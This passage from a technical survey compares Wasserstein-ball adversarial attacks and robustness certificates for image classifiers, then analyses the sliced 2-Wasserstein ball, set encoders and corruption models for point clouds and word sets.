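In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu tested projection onto a Wasserstein ball using two random distributions over 400 points, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797. They projected the second onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the first. An exact projection would end on the boundary, at distance 0.5. Projected Sinkhorn ended at 0.267, and at 0.437 with the weakest entropy term that did not cause numerical failure. With a radius of 1.0, the second distribution was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but projected Sinkhorn moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

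This error builds up over an attack. If the gradient steps are small, each projection can pull the image back towards the original by more than the last step moved it away. The search then stays near the centre of the ball, where the model is usually correct.

Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by optimizing over the coupling matrix. They choose $P$ directly and read off the changed image as its column sums, $P^\top\mathbf{1}$:

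$$\max_{P\ge 0}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(P^\top \mathbf{1}),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\mathbf{1}=x,\;\; \sum_{i,j}P_{ij}C_{ij}\le\delta.$$

The budget $\delta$ is $\varepsilon$ times the total mass of the image. The constraints are now linear in $P$, which makes two accurate methods practical.

Dual projection is an exact projection for PGD. After a gradient step, the matrix $G$ usually violates the constraints. The method picks a penalty $\psi$ per unit of distance, subtracts $\psi C$ from $G$, and projects each row separately onto the nonnegative rows with the right total, which takes little more than a sort. It then raises $\psi$ if the resulting coupling's total transport distance exceeds $\delta$, and lowers it if the distance is below $\delta$. Halving the range of possible values each round gives an accurate answer after about 15 rounds.

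The Frank-Wolfe method needs no Euclidean projection. At each step it finds the admissible coupling $\hat P$ that most increases a linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way towards it:

$$P \leftarrow (1-\eta_t)P+\eta_t\hat P,\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{t+1}.$$

A weighted average of two admissible couplings is admissible, so the search cannot leave the ball. Finding $\hat P$ exactly means solving a linear program, but recovering the solution is unstable because a tiny numerical error can produce a different coupling that exceeds the budget. Wu and colleagues therefore add a small entropy term to this step. Their attack is still strong, so the entropy term caused problems in projected Sinkhorn because of how it affected the projection.

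The two methods can produce pixel values above 1, so a final step replaces each coupling with one that gives a valid image within the budget. This weakens the attack, in some cases considerably. It raised accuracy under dual projection from 42.6 to 63.4 per cent on MNIST at radius 0.1, but only from 0.2 to 3.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.005. The table compares the attacks on the same ordinary classifier and gives the order of magnitude of the computation in one iteration of the projection or linear step.

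| Attack | Cost per iteration, full coupling | Cost per iteration, $k \times k$ window | CIFAR-10 accuracy at radius 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, 2019 setting | $n^2$ | $nk^2$ | 85.7% |
| Projected Sinkhorn, weaker entropy term | $n^2$ | $nk^2$ | 65.6% |
| PGD with dual projection | $n^2\log n$ | $nk^2\log k$ | 3.4% |
| Frank-Wolfe | $n^2$ | $nk^2$ | 3.7% |

The 2019 attack needed a radius of 0.1, twenty times larger, to do similar damage. The stronger attacks were also faster. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, an iteration of dual projection ran five to seven times faster than one of projected Sinkhorn, despite the extra logarithm, and a Frank-Wolfe iteration was two to three times faster than one of dual projection. Dual projection and Frank-Wolfe needed 15 iterations per step on CIFAR-10, compared with 79 for projected Sinkhorn with the weaker entropy term. This speed allowed Wu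 and colleagues to attack ImageNet too, though on only 100 images. At radius 0.005, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 38.1 per cent under the best projected Sinkhorn attack and to 7 per cent under dual projection.

A weak search also produces a weak defence, because the model trains on whatever examples the search finds. Wu and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model with projected Sinkhorn and another with Frank-Wolfe, then tested each against all three attacks at radius 0.005. The first model classified 41.2 per cent of images correctly under all three, and the second 56.8 per cent. On MNIST at radius 0.5, the figures were 0.6 and 59.7 per cent. High accuracy under attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness without separate evidence that the attack searches well. This applies to any ball whose worst case can only be approximated, even when the projection is exact.

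Inaccurate search can also give a false impression of the ball. Wong and colleagues observed that Wasserstein perturbations follow the shapes of objects in an image, while $\ell_\infty$ perturbations also change the background. Wu and colleagues found that their accurate attacks moved only a few pixels. When they increased the entropy term, the perturbations followed object shapes again. The pattern that made Wasserstein perturbations seem natural therefore came at least partly from the entropy term.

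### Partial Sinkhorn

Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2026), in *Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization*, return to Sinkhorn scaling but apply the budget to the average perturbation over a whole dataset. This constraint defines a data-distribution ball, although their algorithm also uses a separate coupling for each image.

An attacker with a budget shared across examples may waste it on those the model already gets wrong. Cross-entropy has a steeper gradient on these examples, so simply maximizing the average loss pushes them further into the wrong class. An entropy term on the couplings discourages such large movements. The algorithm replaces the loss with a linear approximation, rescales only the rows of each coupling so that their sums match the original image, and adjusts a shared penalty until the average transport cost fits the budget. The column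 sums are unconstrained and form the perturbed images. The algorithm then repeats these steps with a new linear approximation.

The link to transport is weaker than the name suggests. Bertolace and colleagues prove that their transport formulation is equivalent to a simpler problem with a limit on average absolute change, but the proof assigns the same transport cost to every move between different pixels. Moving mass to the next pixel therefore has the same transport cost as moving it across the image, and the total reduces to the $\ell_1$ distance. This removes the dependence on distance that motivated the Wasserstein ball.

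Bertolace and colleagues tested their attack, Partial Sinkhorn, only in small experiments on linear classifiers that separate two MNIST digits, 0 from 1 and 3 from 8. For the same average absolute change, it caused more errors than the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign. The difference was largest when the change was small. They did not compare it with PGD, dual projection or Frank-Wolfe, and their convergence proof assumes a loss that is convex in the input, which excludes most neural networks. The attack therefore does little to change the 2020 conclusions about balls around single images.

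### Certificates from flows between neighbouring pixels

A certificate would prove robustness for every image in the ball, which an attack cannot do. Many certification methods for norm balls track an interval of possible values for each pixel through the network. Wong and colleagues explain that this fails for a Wasserstein ball because moving mass between a pixel and its neighbours adds little to the distance, so any single pixel can become very dark or very bright even in a small ball. The intervals have to allow for this at every pixel at once, although no image in the ball could contain all of those changes together, and they become too wide to prove anything.

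Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, avoid intervals by describing a perturbation as a flow. On a pixel grid, mass can travel any distance in steps between neighbours, so a list $\delta$ of the net amounts crossing each border describes the whole change. A 28 by 28 image has 1,512 such borders, compared with 614,656 ordered pairs of pixels. If distance means horizontal plus vertical steps, then

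$$W_1(x,x')=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_1,$$

where the minimum runs over all flows that turn $x$ into $x'$. A Wasserstein ball around an image thus becomes an $\ell_1$ ball of flows, for which certificates already exist.

They use randomized smoothing, but they add the noise to the flows. Let $p$ be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. After converting to Euclidean distance between pixels, the condition that Levine and Feizi prove gives a certified radius of

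$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{4}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.01$ and $p = 0.99$, no perturbation within a radius of about 0.0115 can change the label.

Adding noise to flows works better than adding it to pixels because noise on the flow between two neighboring pixels subtracts from one exactly what it adds to the other. Within a patch of $k \times k$ pixels these changes cancel, so only noise on flows across the patch's edge changes its total brightness. The variance of that total is $4k\sigma^2$, compared with $k^2\sigma^2$ for independent noise on every pixel. For a patch ten pixels wide, the variances are $40\sigma^2$ and $100\sigma^2$. The best median certified radius on MNIST was 0.0132 with noise on flows and 0.0062 with noise on pixels.

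The certified radii are still tiny. On MNIST, a radius of 0.0132 corresponds to moving 1.3 per cent of the mass by one pixel. On CIFAR-10, the best median certified radius was 0.000223, with 77.57 per cent accuracy on clean images. Wu and colleagues' smallest attack radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.001, more than four times larger, and attacks at that radius reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 30.3 per cent.

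The number of noisy copies accounts for part of the limit. Levine and Feizi use 10,000 copies and require 95 per cent confidence, so $p$ can be no higher than about 0.9997 even if every copy gets the same label. This caps the radius at roughly $2.03\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0.005$, the cap and the median radius they report are both 0.0101. More copies would therefore have given at least half of the images a larger certificate without changing the model.

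On MNIST, the smoothed model withstood the 2019 attack up to a median radius about a hundred times larger than the certified one. Levine and Feizi concluded that the field needed both better certificates and better attacks. Wu and colleagues' 2020 results suggest that a good part of the gap was due to the attack, but they did not attack the smoothed model, so we can't tell how much from the published figures.

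In *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Wegel, Assion and colleagues use the same flows without noise. Turning a flow into an image takes only additions and subtractions, so they can merge this step into a network's first layer. This gives an equivalent network that takes flows as input, and any existing method for certifying $\ell_1$ balls applies to it. Excluding flows that would give a pixel negative brightness makes the certificate larger, by a factor of about 1.6 in a linear example.

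On a three-layer network for MNIST, Wegel and colleagues certified radii about four times those of Wasserstein smoothing, at a similar accuracy of around 98 per cent. However, their verification method scales badly with depth, while smoothing works for a network of any depth. They also ran an attack directly on flows. In what they describe as first experiments, it needed perturbations about 1.2 times larger than the 2019 attack but took around 160 times less computing time.

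A test on time series suggests that the two-dimensional grid is not the main obstacle. In one dimension, only one flow turns a given signal into another, so the $\ell_1$ norm of the flow equals the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) still found that Wasserstein smoothing gave some protection against small attacks but no reasonable defence in two examples with perturbations of around 0.06.

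### Translation, rotation and blur

The Wasserstein ball was meant to cover ordinary changes such as small shifts, so a model trained against it ought to handle them better. Hu and colleagues tested this with models trained on their own stronger attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Shifts are measured as a share of image width, and blur as filter width in pixels.

| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, defended | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, defended |
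|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Shift, 10% | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift, 20% | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation, 10° | 97.7 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation, 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, 3 pixels | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

Hu and colleagues count blur on CIFAR-10 as the only case where the defence worked. Even there, accuracy fell to 24.7 per cent at the widest filter. The defended model also did better than the ordinary model on CIFAR-10 images rotated by 20 degrees, but worse at smaller angles. The CIFAR-10 shifts are a poor test of the defence because they hardly affected the ordinary model. On MNIST, a 20 per cent shift cut both models' accuracy to about half, so the defence made almost no difference even though there was plenty of room for improvement.

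One explanation is that the training never included changes of this kind. The 5 by 5 window allows a shift of at most two pixels, while a 20 per cent shift of an MNIST image is more than five. The window may also explain why the defended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack stayed at 43 per cent while the budget grew eightfold. In a full Wasserstein ball, a large enough budget would let the attacker rearrange the image completely, so the constant accuracy probably reflects the limits of the search.

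A larger radius could admit perturbations that change an image's correct label. Shifting a whole image by two pixels moves it a Wasserstein distance of 2, but a ball of that radius also lets a fifth of the mass travel ten pixels. In a 28-pixel image, that could be enough to redraw one digit as another, and the model would still be trained to predict the old label. Hu and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the ball to smooth movements, in which neighbouring mass travels in similar directions. One way to do this is to limit the variance of the displacements. A pure shift moves all mass equally and has zero variance, so the limit would admit it while excluding many scattered rearrangements. But the limit is not convex in the coupling, so it doesn't fit into existing projection methods, and Hu and colleagues left it as an open problem.

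## The case for the sliced 2-Wasserstein ball

Wasserstein attacks on images move brightness between fixed pixels, but in a point cloud or a set of keywords, the elements themselves move and their number can change. Chen and colleagues chose the sliced 2-Wasserstein distance to define admissible perturbations of such inputs. It compares empirical measures, so it ignores the order of the elements and works for sets of different sizes. It also depends on how far an element moves, whereas only counting changed elements would treat a synonym and an unrelated word alike.

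The full Wasserstein distance has the same properties, but computing it requires finding the best coupling between two sets, which takes on the order of $n^3 \log n$ operations for sets of $n$ elements. The sliced distance needs only projections and sorting. Chen and colleagues also ruled out listing every corrupted version of a set, because the list grows too fast. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to delete 10 elements from a set of 100.

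### Matching by rank on a line

Slicing works because the cheapest coupling between two distributions on a line always pairs them in order. Suppose two equal masses start at $a \le b$ and have to end at $c \le d$. Sending $a$ to $c$ and $b$ to $d$ never costs more than the crossed alternative, because

$$(a-d)^2+(b-c)^2-\big[(a-c)^2+(b-d)^2\big]=2(b-a)(d-c)\ge 0.$$

Swapping the destinations of crossed trips therefore never raises the cost. Once no crossings remain, the lowest mass goes to the lowest destination, the next lowest to the next, and so on. In the earlier example, where the points 0 and 4 moved to 1 and 7, the formula gives $2\cdot4\cdot6=48$. Each point has mass $\tfrac12$, so the crossed coupling costs 24 more than the ordered one, which matches the costs of 29 and 5. Peyré proves the same result for every cost that is a convex function of the displacement.

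This pairing is known as quantile matching. The quantile function $Q_\mu(t)$ gives the position at which the share of mass at or below it first reaches $t$. Pairing by rank means pairing equal values of $t$, so

$$W(\mu,\nu)^2=\int_0^1\big(Q_\mu(t)-Q_\nu(t)\big)^2\,dt.$$

For a set of $n$ numbers, $Q_\mu$ is a staircase whose steps all have width $1/n$. If both sets have $n$ elements, the steps line up and the integral becomes a sum over the sorted lists:

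$$W(\mu,\nu)^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\big)^2,$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest element.

If the sets have different sizes, the steps have different widths and some elements must split their mass. *Learning with Differentially Private (Sliced) Wasserstein Gradients* (Rodríguez-Vítores, Lalanne and Loubes, 2025) gives an exact formula for this case. In a set of $n$ numbers, the $i$-th smallest occupies the interval from $(i-1)/n$ to $i/n$. Each pair of elements, one from each set, contributes its squared difference times the length of the overlap between the two intervals, and the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the sum of these contributions. For example, in the lists $0,0,1,1$ and $0,0,1$, the third element of the longer list occupies $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac34$, and the second element of the shorter list occupies $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac23$. These intervals overlap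 by $\tfrac16$, and the elements differ by 1. All other overlapping pairs have equal elements, so the squared distance is $\tfrac16$.

Chen and colleagues use a simpler approximation. They fix a number $H$ and, for each $h$ from 1 to $H$, read the element at position

$$q_h=\Big\lceil \frac{n}{H}\,h\Big\rceil$$

of the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. Every set then gives $H$ numbers, whatever its size. With $H=4$, both lists above give $0,0,1,1$, so the approximate cost is 0 and the missing element goes unnoticed. With $H=12$, the rule gives the correct $\tfrac16$.

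The index rule is exact whenever $H$ is a multiple of both set sizes, because it then repeats every element of a set equally often. But *Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein Embedding for Multisets and Measures* (Amir and Dym, 2025) explains that no practical $H$ works for all sizes, because the smallest number divisible by every size up to $N$ grows exponentially with $N$. That number is 6 for $N = 3$ and more than 232 million for $N = 20$.

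### Averaging over directions

Points in two or more dimensions have no natural order, but their projections onto a line do. Choose a unit vector $\omega$ in $d$-dimensional space and replace each element $x$ with the number $\omega\cdot x$. The resulting one-dimensional distribution, written $\mu^\omega$, is a slice of $\mu$. The sliced 2-Wasserstein distance, $SW$ from here on, averages the squared cost over all directions:

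$$SW(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[W(\mu^\omega,\nu^\omega)^2\big]\Big)^{1/2},$$

with $\omega$ uniform on the unit sphere. The sliced ball of radius $\rho$ around a set $S$ is

$$\Gamma_{SW}(S)=\{S' : SW(\mu_S,\mu_{S'})\le\rho\}.$$

The sliced-Wasserstein distance is much older than its use in defining a perturbation ball. Rodríguez-Vítores and colleagues credit the distance to Rabin and colleagues (2011) and Bonneel and colleagues (2015). Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues (2022) write in *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances* that it was introduced to avoid the computational burden of the full Wasserstein distance. Early on, researchers used it to compute barycenters, which are averages of several distributions, and later to train generative models. So far, only Chen and colleagues appear to have used it to bound changes to a single input.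 The case for the sliced ball therefore rests on general properties of the distance and on the experiments in one paper.

The unit square from the discussion of norm balls illustrates the calculation. Its corners are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the perturbation moves $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$. The table lists the sorted projections and the squared cost for four directions, given as angles from the horizontal axis.

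| Direction | Original square | Changed set | Squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 1 |
| 45° | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 1.41 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 2.83 | 0.5 |
| 90° | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 135° | −0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 | 0.25 |

The squared transport distances average 0.4375 over the four slices, so the estimate of $SW$ is about 0.66. Averaging over every direction gives about 0.65. The full Wasserstein distance is 1, because a quarter of the mass moves a distance of 2 and $\tfrac14\cdot4=1$. Listing the corners in a different order changes none of the sorted projections, so the sliced distance between the two orderings is 0.

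At 135 degrees, the moved corner falls from 0 to −1.41 and passes another corner at −0.71. If every corner stayed paired with its original, the mean squared distance in this slice would be 0.5. Pairing by rank reduces it to 0.25. At 0 degrees, the moved corner stays ranked highest. The sliced distance can use a different pairing in each direction, even if no single coupling between the two sets is best in all of them, while the full distance has to use one coupling for the whole set.

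With the exact formula for point sets of unequal size, the four-slice estimate is about 0.38 whichever corner of the square is removed. The Euclidean norm with zeros in the empty row gave different results for different corners.

### The link to $W$ and the Euclidean ball

In $d$ dimensions, the sliced distance is at most the full distance divided by $\sqrt d$. To prove this, take the best coupling $P$ for the full distance and use it in every slice. It may not be the best coupling there, so it gives an upper bound on the cost:

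$$W(\mu^\omega,\nu^\omega)^2\le\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\big(\omega\cdot(x_i-y_j)\big)^2.$$

Now average over $\omega$. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have equal averages, so each averages $1/d$. The average of $(\omega\cdot v)^2$ is therefore $\|v\|^2/d$ for any vector $v$. Applying this to every trip in the coupling gives

$$SW(\mu,\nu)^2\le\frac1d\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\|x_i-y_j\|^2=\frac{W(\mu,\nu)^2}{d}.$$

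Equality holds if the same coupling keeps the projected points in order in every direction. A translation meets this condition because it moves all the projected points in a given direction by the same amount. For example, shifting the whole square one unit to the right gives $W=1$ and $SW=1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. Moving only the corner $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$ also gives $W=1$, but $SW$ is smaller, at 0.65, because the optimal pairing changes in some directions. Enlarging a set uniformly about any point also gives equality.

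If the original and perturbed inputs each consist of a single point, every perturbation is a translation. Then $SW=\|x-x'\|/\sqrt d$, and the sliced ball of radius $\rho$ is a Euclidean ball of radius $\rho\sqrt d$. The $\ell_2$ norm ball is thus a special case of the sliced ball.

The inequality also means that the sliced ball of radius $\rho$ contains the full Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho\sqrt d$. In two dimensions, for instance, the square with the moved corner is inside the sliced ball of radius 0.65 but outside the full ball of radius $0.65\sqrt2\approx0.92$. Two sets in the same sliced ball can be further apart in $W$, by an amount that depends on the dimension and the shapes of the sets.

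The same $\rho$ also permits larger movements in higher dimensions. With $\rho=0.1$, an entire point cloud in three dimensions can shift by about 0.17, and a set of 300-dimensional word vectors by about 1.73. Even with infinitely many slices, $W$ is at least $\sqrt d$ times $SW$, although Chen and colleagues describe slicing as an approximation to the Wasserstein distance. A radius chosen for $W$ would therefore be much too large for $SW$ in a high-dimensional space.

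Like $W$, $SW$ is a metric. It is zero only between identical distributions, because the slices in all directions together determine a distribution. A few slices may not be enough to tell two distributions apart. For example, the sets $\{(0,0),(1,1)\}$ and $\{(0,1),(1,0)\}$ have identical projections onto both coordinate axes but differ in every other direction. At 45 degrees, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between their projections is 0.5.

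Nietert and colleagues note that $SW$ also induces the same topology as $W$, so a sequence of distributions converges to a limit in one distance exactly when it does in the other. As the radius shrinks to zero, the distributions in the sliced ball therefore converge to the original distribution in $W$ too. This equivalence does not bound the gap between the two distances at a given radius, which is what matters for a threat model.

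### An encoder with the same geometry

The simplest set encoders average the features of the elements or take the largest value in each coordinate. Chen and colleagues argue that such pooling ignores the distance that defines their ball, and they use an encoder whose Euclidean distances approximate $SW$. Naderializadeh, Kolouri and colleagues (2021), in *Set Representation Learning with Generalized Sliced-Wasserstein Embeddings*, designed it to avoid comparing every pair of sets, which requires a quadratic number of distance calculations during training. It encodes each set once:

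1. Choose a number of directions and a reference set of points.
2. Project the input and the reference set onto each direction, and sort the projections.
3. Subtract the sorted reference values from the sorted input values, rank by rank. If the sizes differ, interpolate first.
4. Concatenate the differences from all directions into one vector.

Naderializadeh and colleagues show that in each slice, the embedding's length, suitably scaled, equals the Wasserstein distance between the input and the reference set. The distance between two embeddings likewise equals the Wasserstein distance between the two inputs, because both embeddings subtract the same reference values, which cancel. More generally, Peyré explains that representing a distribution on a line by its quantile function preserves Wasserstein distances exactly.

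Chen and colleagues leave out the subtraction. With $R$ random directions and $H$ ranks, their embedding of a set $S$ is

$$f(S)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{RH}}\Big(T^{\omega_r}_S[q_h]\Big)_{r=1,\dots,R;\;h=1,\dots,H},$$

where $T^{\omega_r}_S$ is the sorted list of projections in direction $\omega_r$. They describe the reference points as learnable, but the positions of these points do not appear in the formula. Only their number, $H$, affects the output.

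For the square, four directions and $H=4$ give a vector of 16 numbers, which is the second column of the table divided by $\sqrt{16}=4$. The third column, also divided by 4, is the vector for the changed set. The squared differences between the two columns add up to 7, so the Euclidean distance between the vectors is $\sqrt{7/16}\approx0.66$, the same as the four-slice estimate of $SW$.

Chen and colleagues prove that this Euclidean distance always equals the approximation of $SW$ that uses the same $R$ directions and $H$ ranks. It exactly equals the average over those $R$ slices if $H$ is a multiple of both set sizes. Computing $SW$ itself would also require every direction. Their argument about the sliced ball assumes that $R$ and $H$ are large enough to make the difference negligible, so it treats the embedding distance as $SW$.

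That assumption is easier to justify for their point clouds than for their other tasks. All the clouds have 1,024 points, and the corruption replaces points without changing their number, so $H=1{,}024$ would make every slice exact. In the ranking and keyword tasks, the corruption adds and deletes elements. With the square and $H=4$, the index rule gives 0.25 for deleting $(1,1)$ and 0.47 for deleting $(0,0)$, but the exact value is 0.38 for both. The rule rounds positions upwards, so it treats the two ends of a sorted list differently. Adding the four opposite directions, which would change nothing in an exact calculation, brings both estimates to 0.375. Random directions should therefore remove much of this bias, but much of it may remain if the encoder uses few directions.

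A small $H$ also changes the weight of individual points. Suppose a set has 1,000 points and $H=100$. In each direction, the encoder uses only the points ranked 10, 20, ..., 1,000. The highest point gets a weight of $\tfrac1{100}$ instead of $\tfrac1{1000}$, and the nine lowest points get none. An outlier could therefore get ten times its proper weight in one direction and none in the opposite direction.

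### Learned slices and features

Random directions are inefficient in high-dimensional spaces because most of them capture little of the difference between two sets. Naderializadeh and colleagues therefore learn the slices during training. They also allow curved slices, which replace $\omega\cdot x$ with the output of a polynomial or a neural network. A single network with several outputs can provide all the slices. *Constrained Sliced Wasserstein Embedding* (2025) continues this work by training the encoder together with the layers before and after it, subject to constraints.

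Some sorting encoders use a fixed set of directions instead. FSPool, a pooling method that Chen and colleagues also test, sorts each feature separately. *SLOSH* (2021), which uses sliced embeddings to search for similar sets, notes that FSPool without learned weights resembles a sliced embedding whose directions are the coordinate axes. On its own, such an encoder could not distinguish $\{(0,0),(1,1)\}$ from $\{(0,1),(1,0)\}$.

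Learned slices can improve predictions, but they also change the distance. If training kept only the horizontal direction, moving the square's corner to $(3,1)$ would give a distance of 1 instead of 0.65. If it kept only the vertical direction, the distance would be 0, and a ball of any radius would allow unlimited horizontal movement. The bound $SW\le W/\sqrt d$ does not apply to learned slices because it depends on averaging over all directions equally. If the slices change during training, a fixed $\rho$ also defines a different ball after each update. The formula of Chen and colleagues avoids this problem by using uniformly random directions.

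Layers before the encoder cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues pass point clouds through an attention network before the encoder, so the embedding distance is a sliced distance between two sets of features. Because the network combines information across points, moving one point can change the features of every other point. A small sliced distance between two raw clouds therefore does not guarantee a small distance between their embeddings. The sliced ball, by contrast, is defined on the original elements.

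Without such layers, the distance between two embeddings never exceeds the Wasserstein distance $W$ between the input sets, provided $H$ is a multiple of the set sizes. Projecting the sets onto a unit direction cannot increase their Wasserstein distance, so the average squared distance over any unit directions is at most $W^2$. A classifier with a known Lipschitz constant on top of the encoder would therefore have a certified radius in the full Wasserstein distance, given by the same formula as for the $\ell_2$ norm. Chen and colleagues do not derive such a certificate.

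### The Fourier alternative

Amir and Dym object to reading the quantile function at a finite number of points. However many points one chooses, some different distributions give the same readings. The readings can also jump when the weights of the elements change slightly, which makes gradient-based training difficult. Their Fourier sliced-Wasserstein embedding instead measures how strongly the quantile function varies at a given frequency. For a random direction $v$ and a random frequency $\xi\ge0$, it computes

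$$E(\mu;v,\xi)=2(1+\xi)\int_0^1 Q_{v\cdot\mu}(t)\cos(2\pi\xi t)\,dt,$$

where $Q_{v\cdot\mu}$ is the quantile function of the slice in direction $v$. Repeating this with $m$ random pairs of direction and frequency gives a vector of $m$ numbers.

Each coordinate depends on the whole quantile function, so no element is skipped and the sets can have different sizes. The cosine transform preserves the total squared difference between two functions. The method draws the frequency $\xi$ with probability density $(1+\xi)^{-2}$, which favors low frequencies, and multiplies the coordinate by $1+\xi$ to compensate. The squared difference between two sets in one coordinate therefore equals $SW^2$ on average.

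Amir and Dym also prove that, for almost every random choice of directions and frequencies, the embedding separates all sets of up to $N$ elements in $d$ dimensions if it has at least $2Nd+1$ coordinates. Sets that differ only in how many times they repeat the same list count as identical. For point clouds of up to 1,024 points in three dimensions, 6,145 coordinates are enough.

With the same number of coordinates, the embedding is also bi-Lipschitz, meaning that there are positive constants $c$ and $C$ such that the distance between two embeddings always lies between $cW$ and $CW$, where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the sets. A small distance between embeddings therefore guarantees that $W$ is small. A sample of sorted projections may not give this guarantee. But the proof shows only that the constants exist, and if $c$ is very small, the guarantee has little practical value.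 For distributions with arbitrary weights, Amir and Dym prove that no embedding into a finite-dimensional Euclidean space can be bi-Lipschitz.

Amir and Dym compared their Fourier embedding with the sorted-projection encoder of Naderializadeh and colleagues on two constructed sets in three dimensions, one with 5 points and the other with 200. The true sliced distance between the sets is 0.0734. The sorted-projection encoder gave distances of less than one millionth at every embedding size from 1 to 10,000, because its interpolation treats both sets as samples from the same continuous distribution. The Fourier embedding gave 0.0326 with 10 coordinates, 0.0639 with 100 and 0.0733 with 1,000. They chose these sets to expose the problem, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary data.

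In another experiment, which is more informative about that, they trained networks to predict the 1-Wasserstein distance between two sets, with either the Fourier embedding or the sorted-projection encoder as the first layer. The table gives the average relative error on six datasets.

| Dataset | Dimension | Points per set | Fourier embedding | Sorted projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy spheres | 3 | 100–299 | 1.4% | 2.2% |
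| Noisy spheres | 6 | 100–299 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Uniform random points | 2 | 256 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| ModelNet, small clouds | 3 | 20–199 | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| ModelNet, large clouds | 3 | 2,047 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gene expression | 2,000 | 20–199 | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The Fourier embedding had lower error on all four datasets with varying set sizes, and sorted projections had lower error on both datasets with a fixed size. Most of the differences are small, but the pattern is consistent with unequal set sizes being the main weakness of sorted projections.

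Chen and colleagues built their method on sorted projections and used the Fourier embedding only as a baseline. Their definition of the sliced ball would work with either encoder. The Fourier version has an advantage when corruption adds or deletes elements, because its squared distances between the original elements remain correct on average, whatever the sizes of the sets.

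## Which perturbations a sliced ball admits

Chen and colleagues want their ball to cover sparse corruption, in which a few elements go wrong and the rest stay as they were. Whether it does depends on how far those few elements move. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the elements each move a distance $r$. Leaving every other element in place gives a coupling with a total squared cost of $\varepsilon r^2$, so $W\le r\sqrt\varepsilon$. Since $SW$ is at most $W/\sqrt d$,

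$$SW\le r\sqrt{\varepsilon/d}.$$

For a cloud of 1,000 points in three dimensions, the sliced ball of radius $\rho=0.0365$ contains any version of the cloud in which 100 points move by 0.2, one point moves by 2, or every point moves by about 0.063.

### Distant outliers

An outlier's contribution to $SW^2$ grows with the square of its distance, so a small ball excludes rare but extreme errors. If the cloud is one unit across and a faulty sensor displaces one of its 1,000 points by 5, $SW$ is between 0.065 and 0.091, well outside the ball. Moving 100 points by 0.2 disturbs far more of the data but stays inside. The ball is therefore a poor model of the errors of a scanner that occasionally reports a stray point on the far wall.

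The exponent matters because the sliced 1-Wasserstein distance averages displacements without squaring them. In three dimensions, projecting a displacement onto a random direction leaves half its length on average, so moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points by $r$ gives a distance of at most $\varepsilon r/2$. In a cloud of 1,000 points, moving 100 points by 0.2 gives a distance of at most 0.01, and so does moving a single point by 20.

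The outliers that Chen and colleagues simulate are never extreme, because each new point falls inside the box that encloses the object. In a cube with sides of length 1, no point can move further than $\sqrt3$, so replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points changes the cloud by a sliced-Wasserstein distance of at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This bound is 0.32 for 10 per cent of the points and 0.63 for 40 per cent.

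The actual cost can be far lower, because each slice pairs the points again by rank. Consider a hollow sphere of radius 1, with points spread evenly over its surface, inside a cube with sides of length 2. Any slice of the sphere is uniform between −1 and 1. Random points from the cube have the same mean and variance as the sphere in every direction, and along the three axes they have exactly the same slices. Working through the quantile formula gives

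$$SW^2=\tfrac23-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|z-z'\|,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are two random points of the corrupted sphere. Replacing 10 per cent of the points costs about 0.016, and replacing 40 per cent costs about 0.036. These values assume a very large number of points, and random variation raises them slightly in a cloud of 1,024. A radius that excludes one distant stray point can therefore admit a sphere with nearly half its points scattered at random.

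Nietert and colleagues give a more general limit for corruption that replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a distribution. Without some restriction on the outliers, the damage has no upper bound. They assume that the clean distribution has bounded spread: in every direction, its $q$-th central moment is at most $\sigma^q$, for some $q>2$. Two distributions that both satisfy this condition and differ in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their mass can be at most about

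$$\sigma\sqrt{2/q}\;\varepsilon^{1/2-1/q}$$

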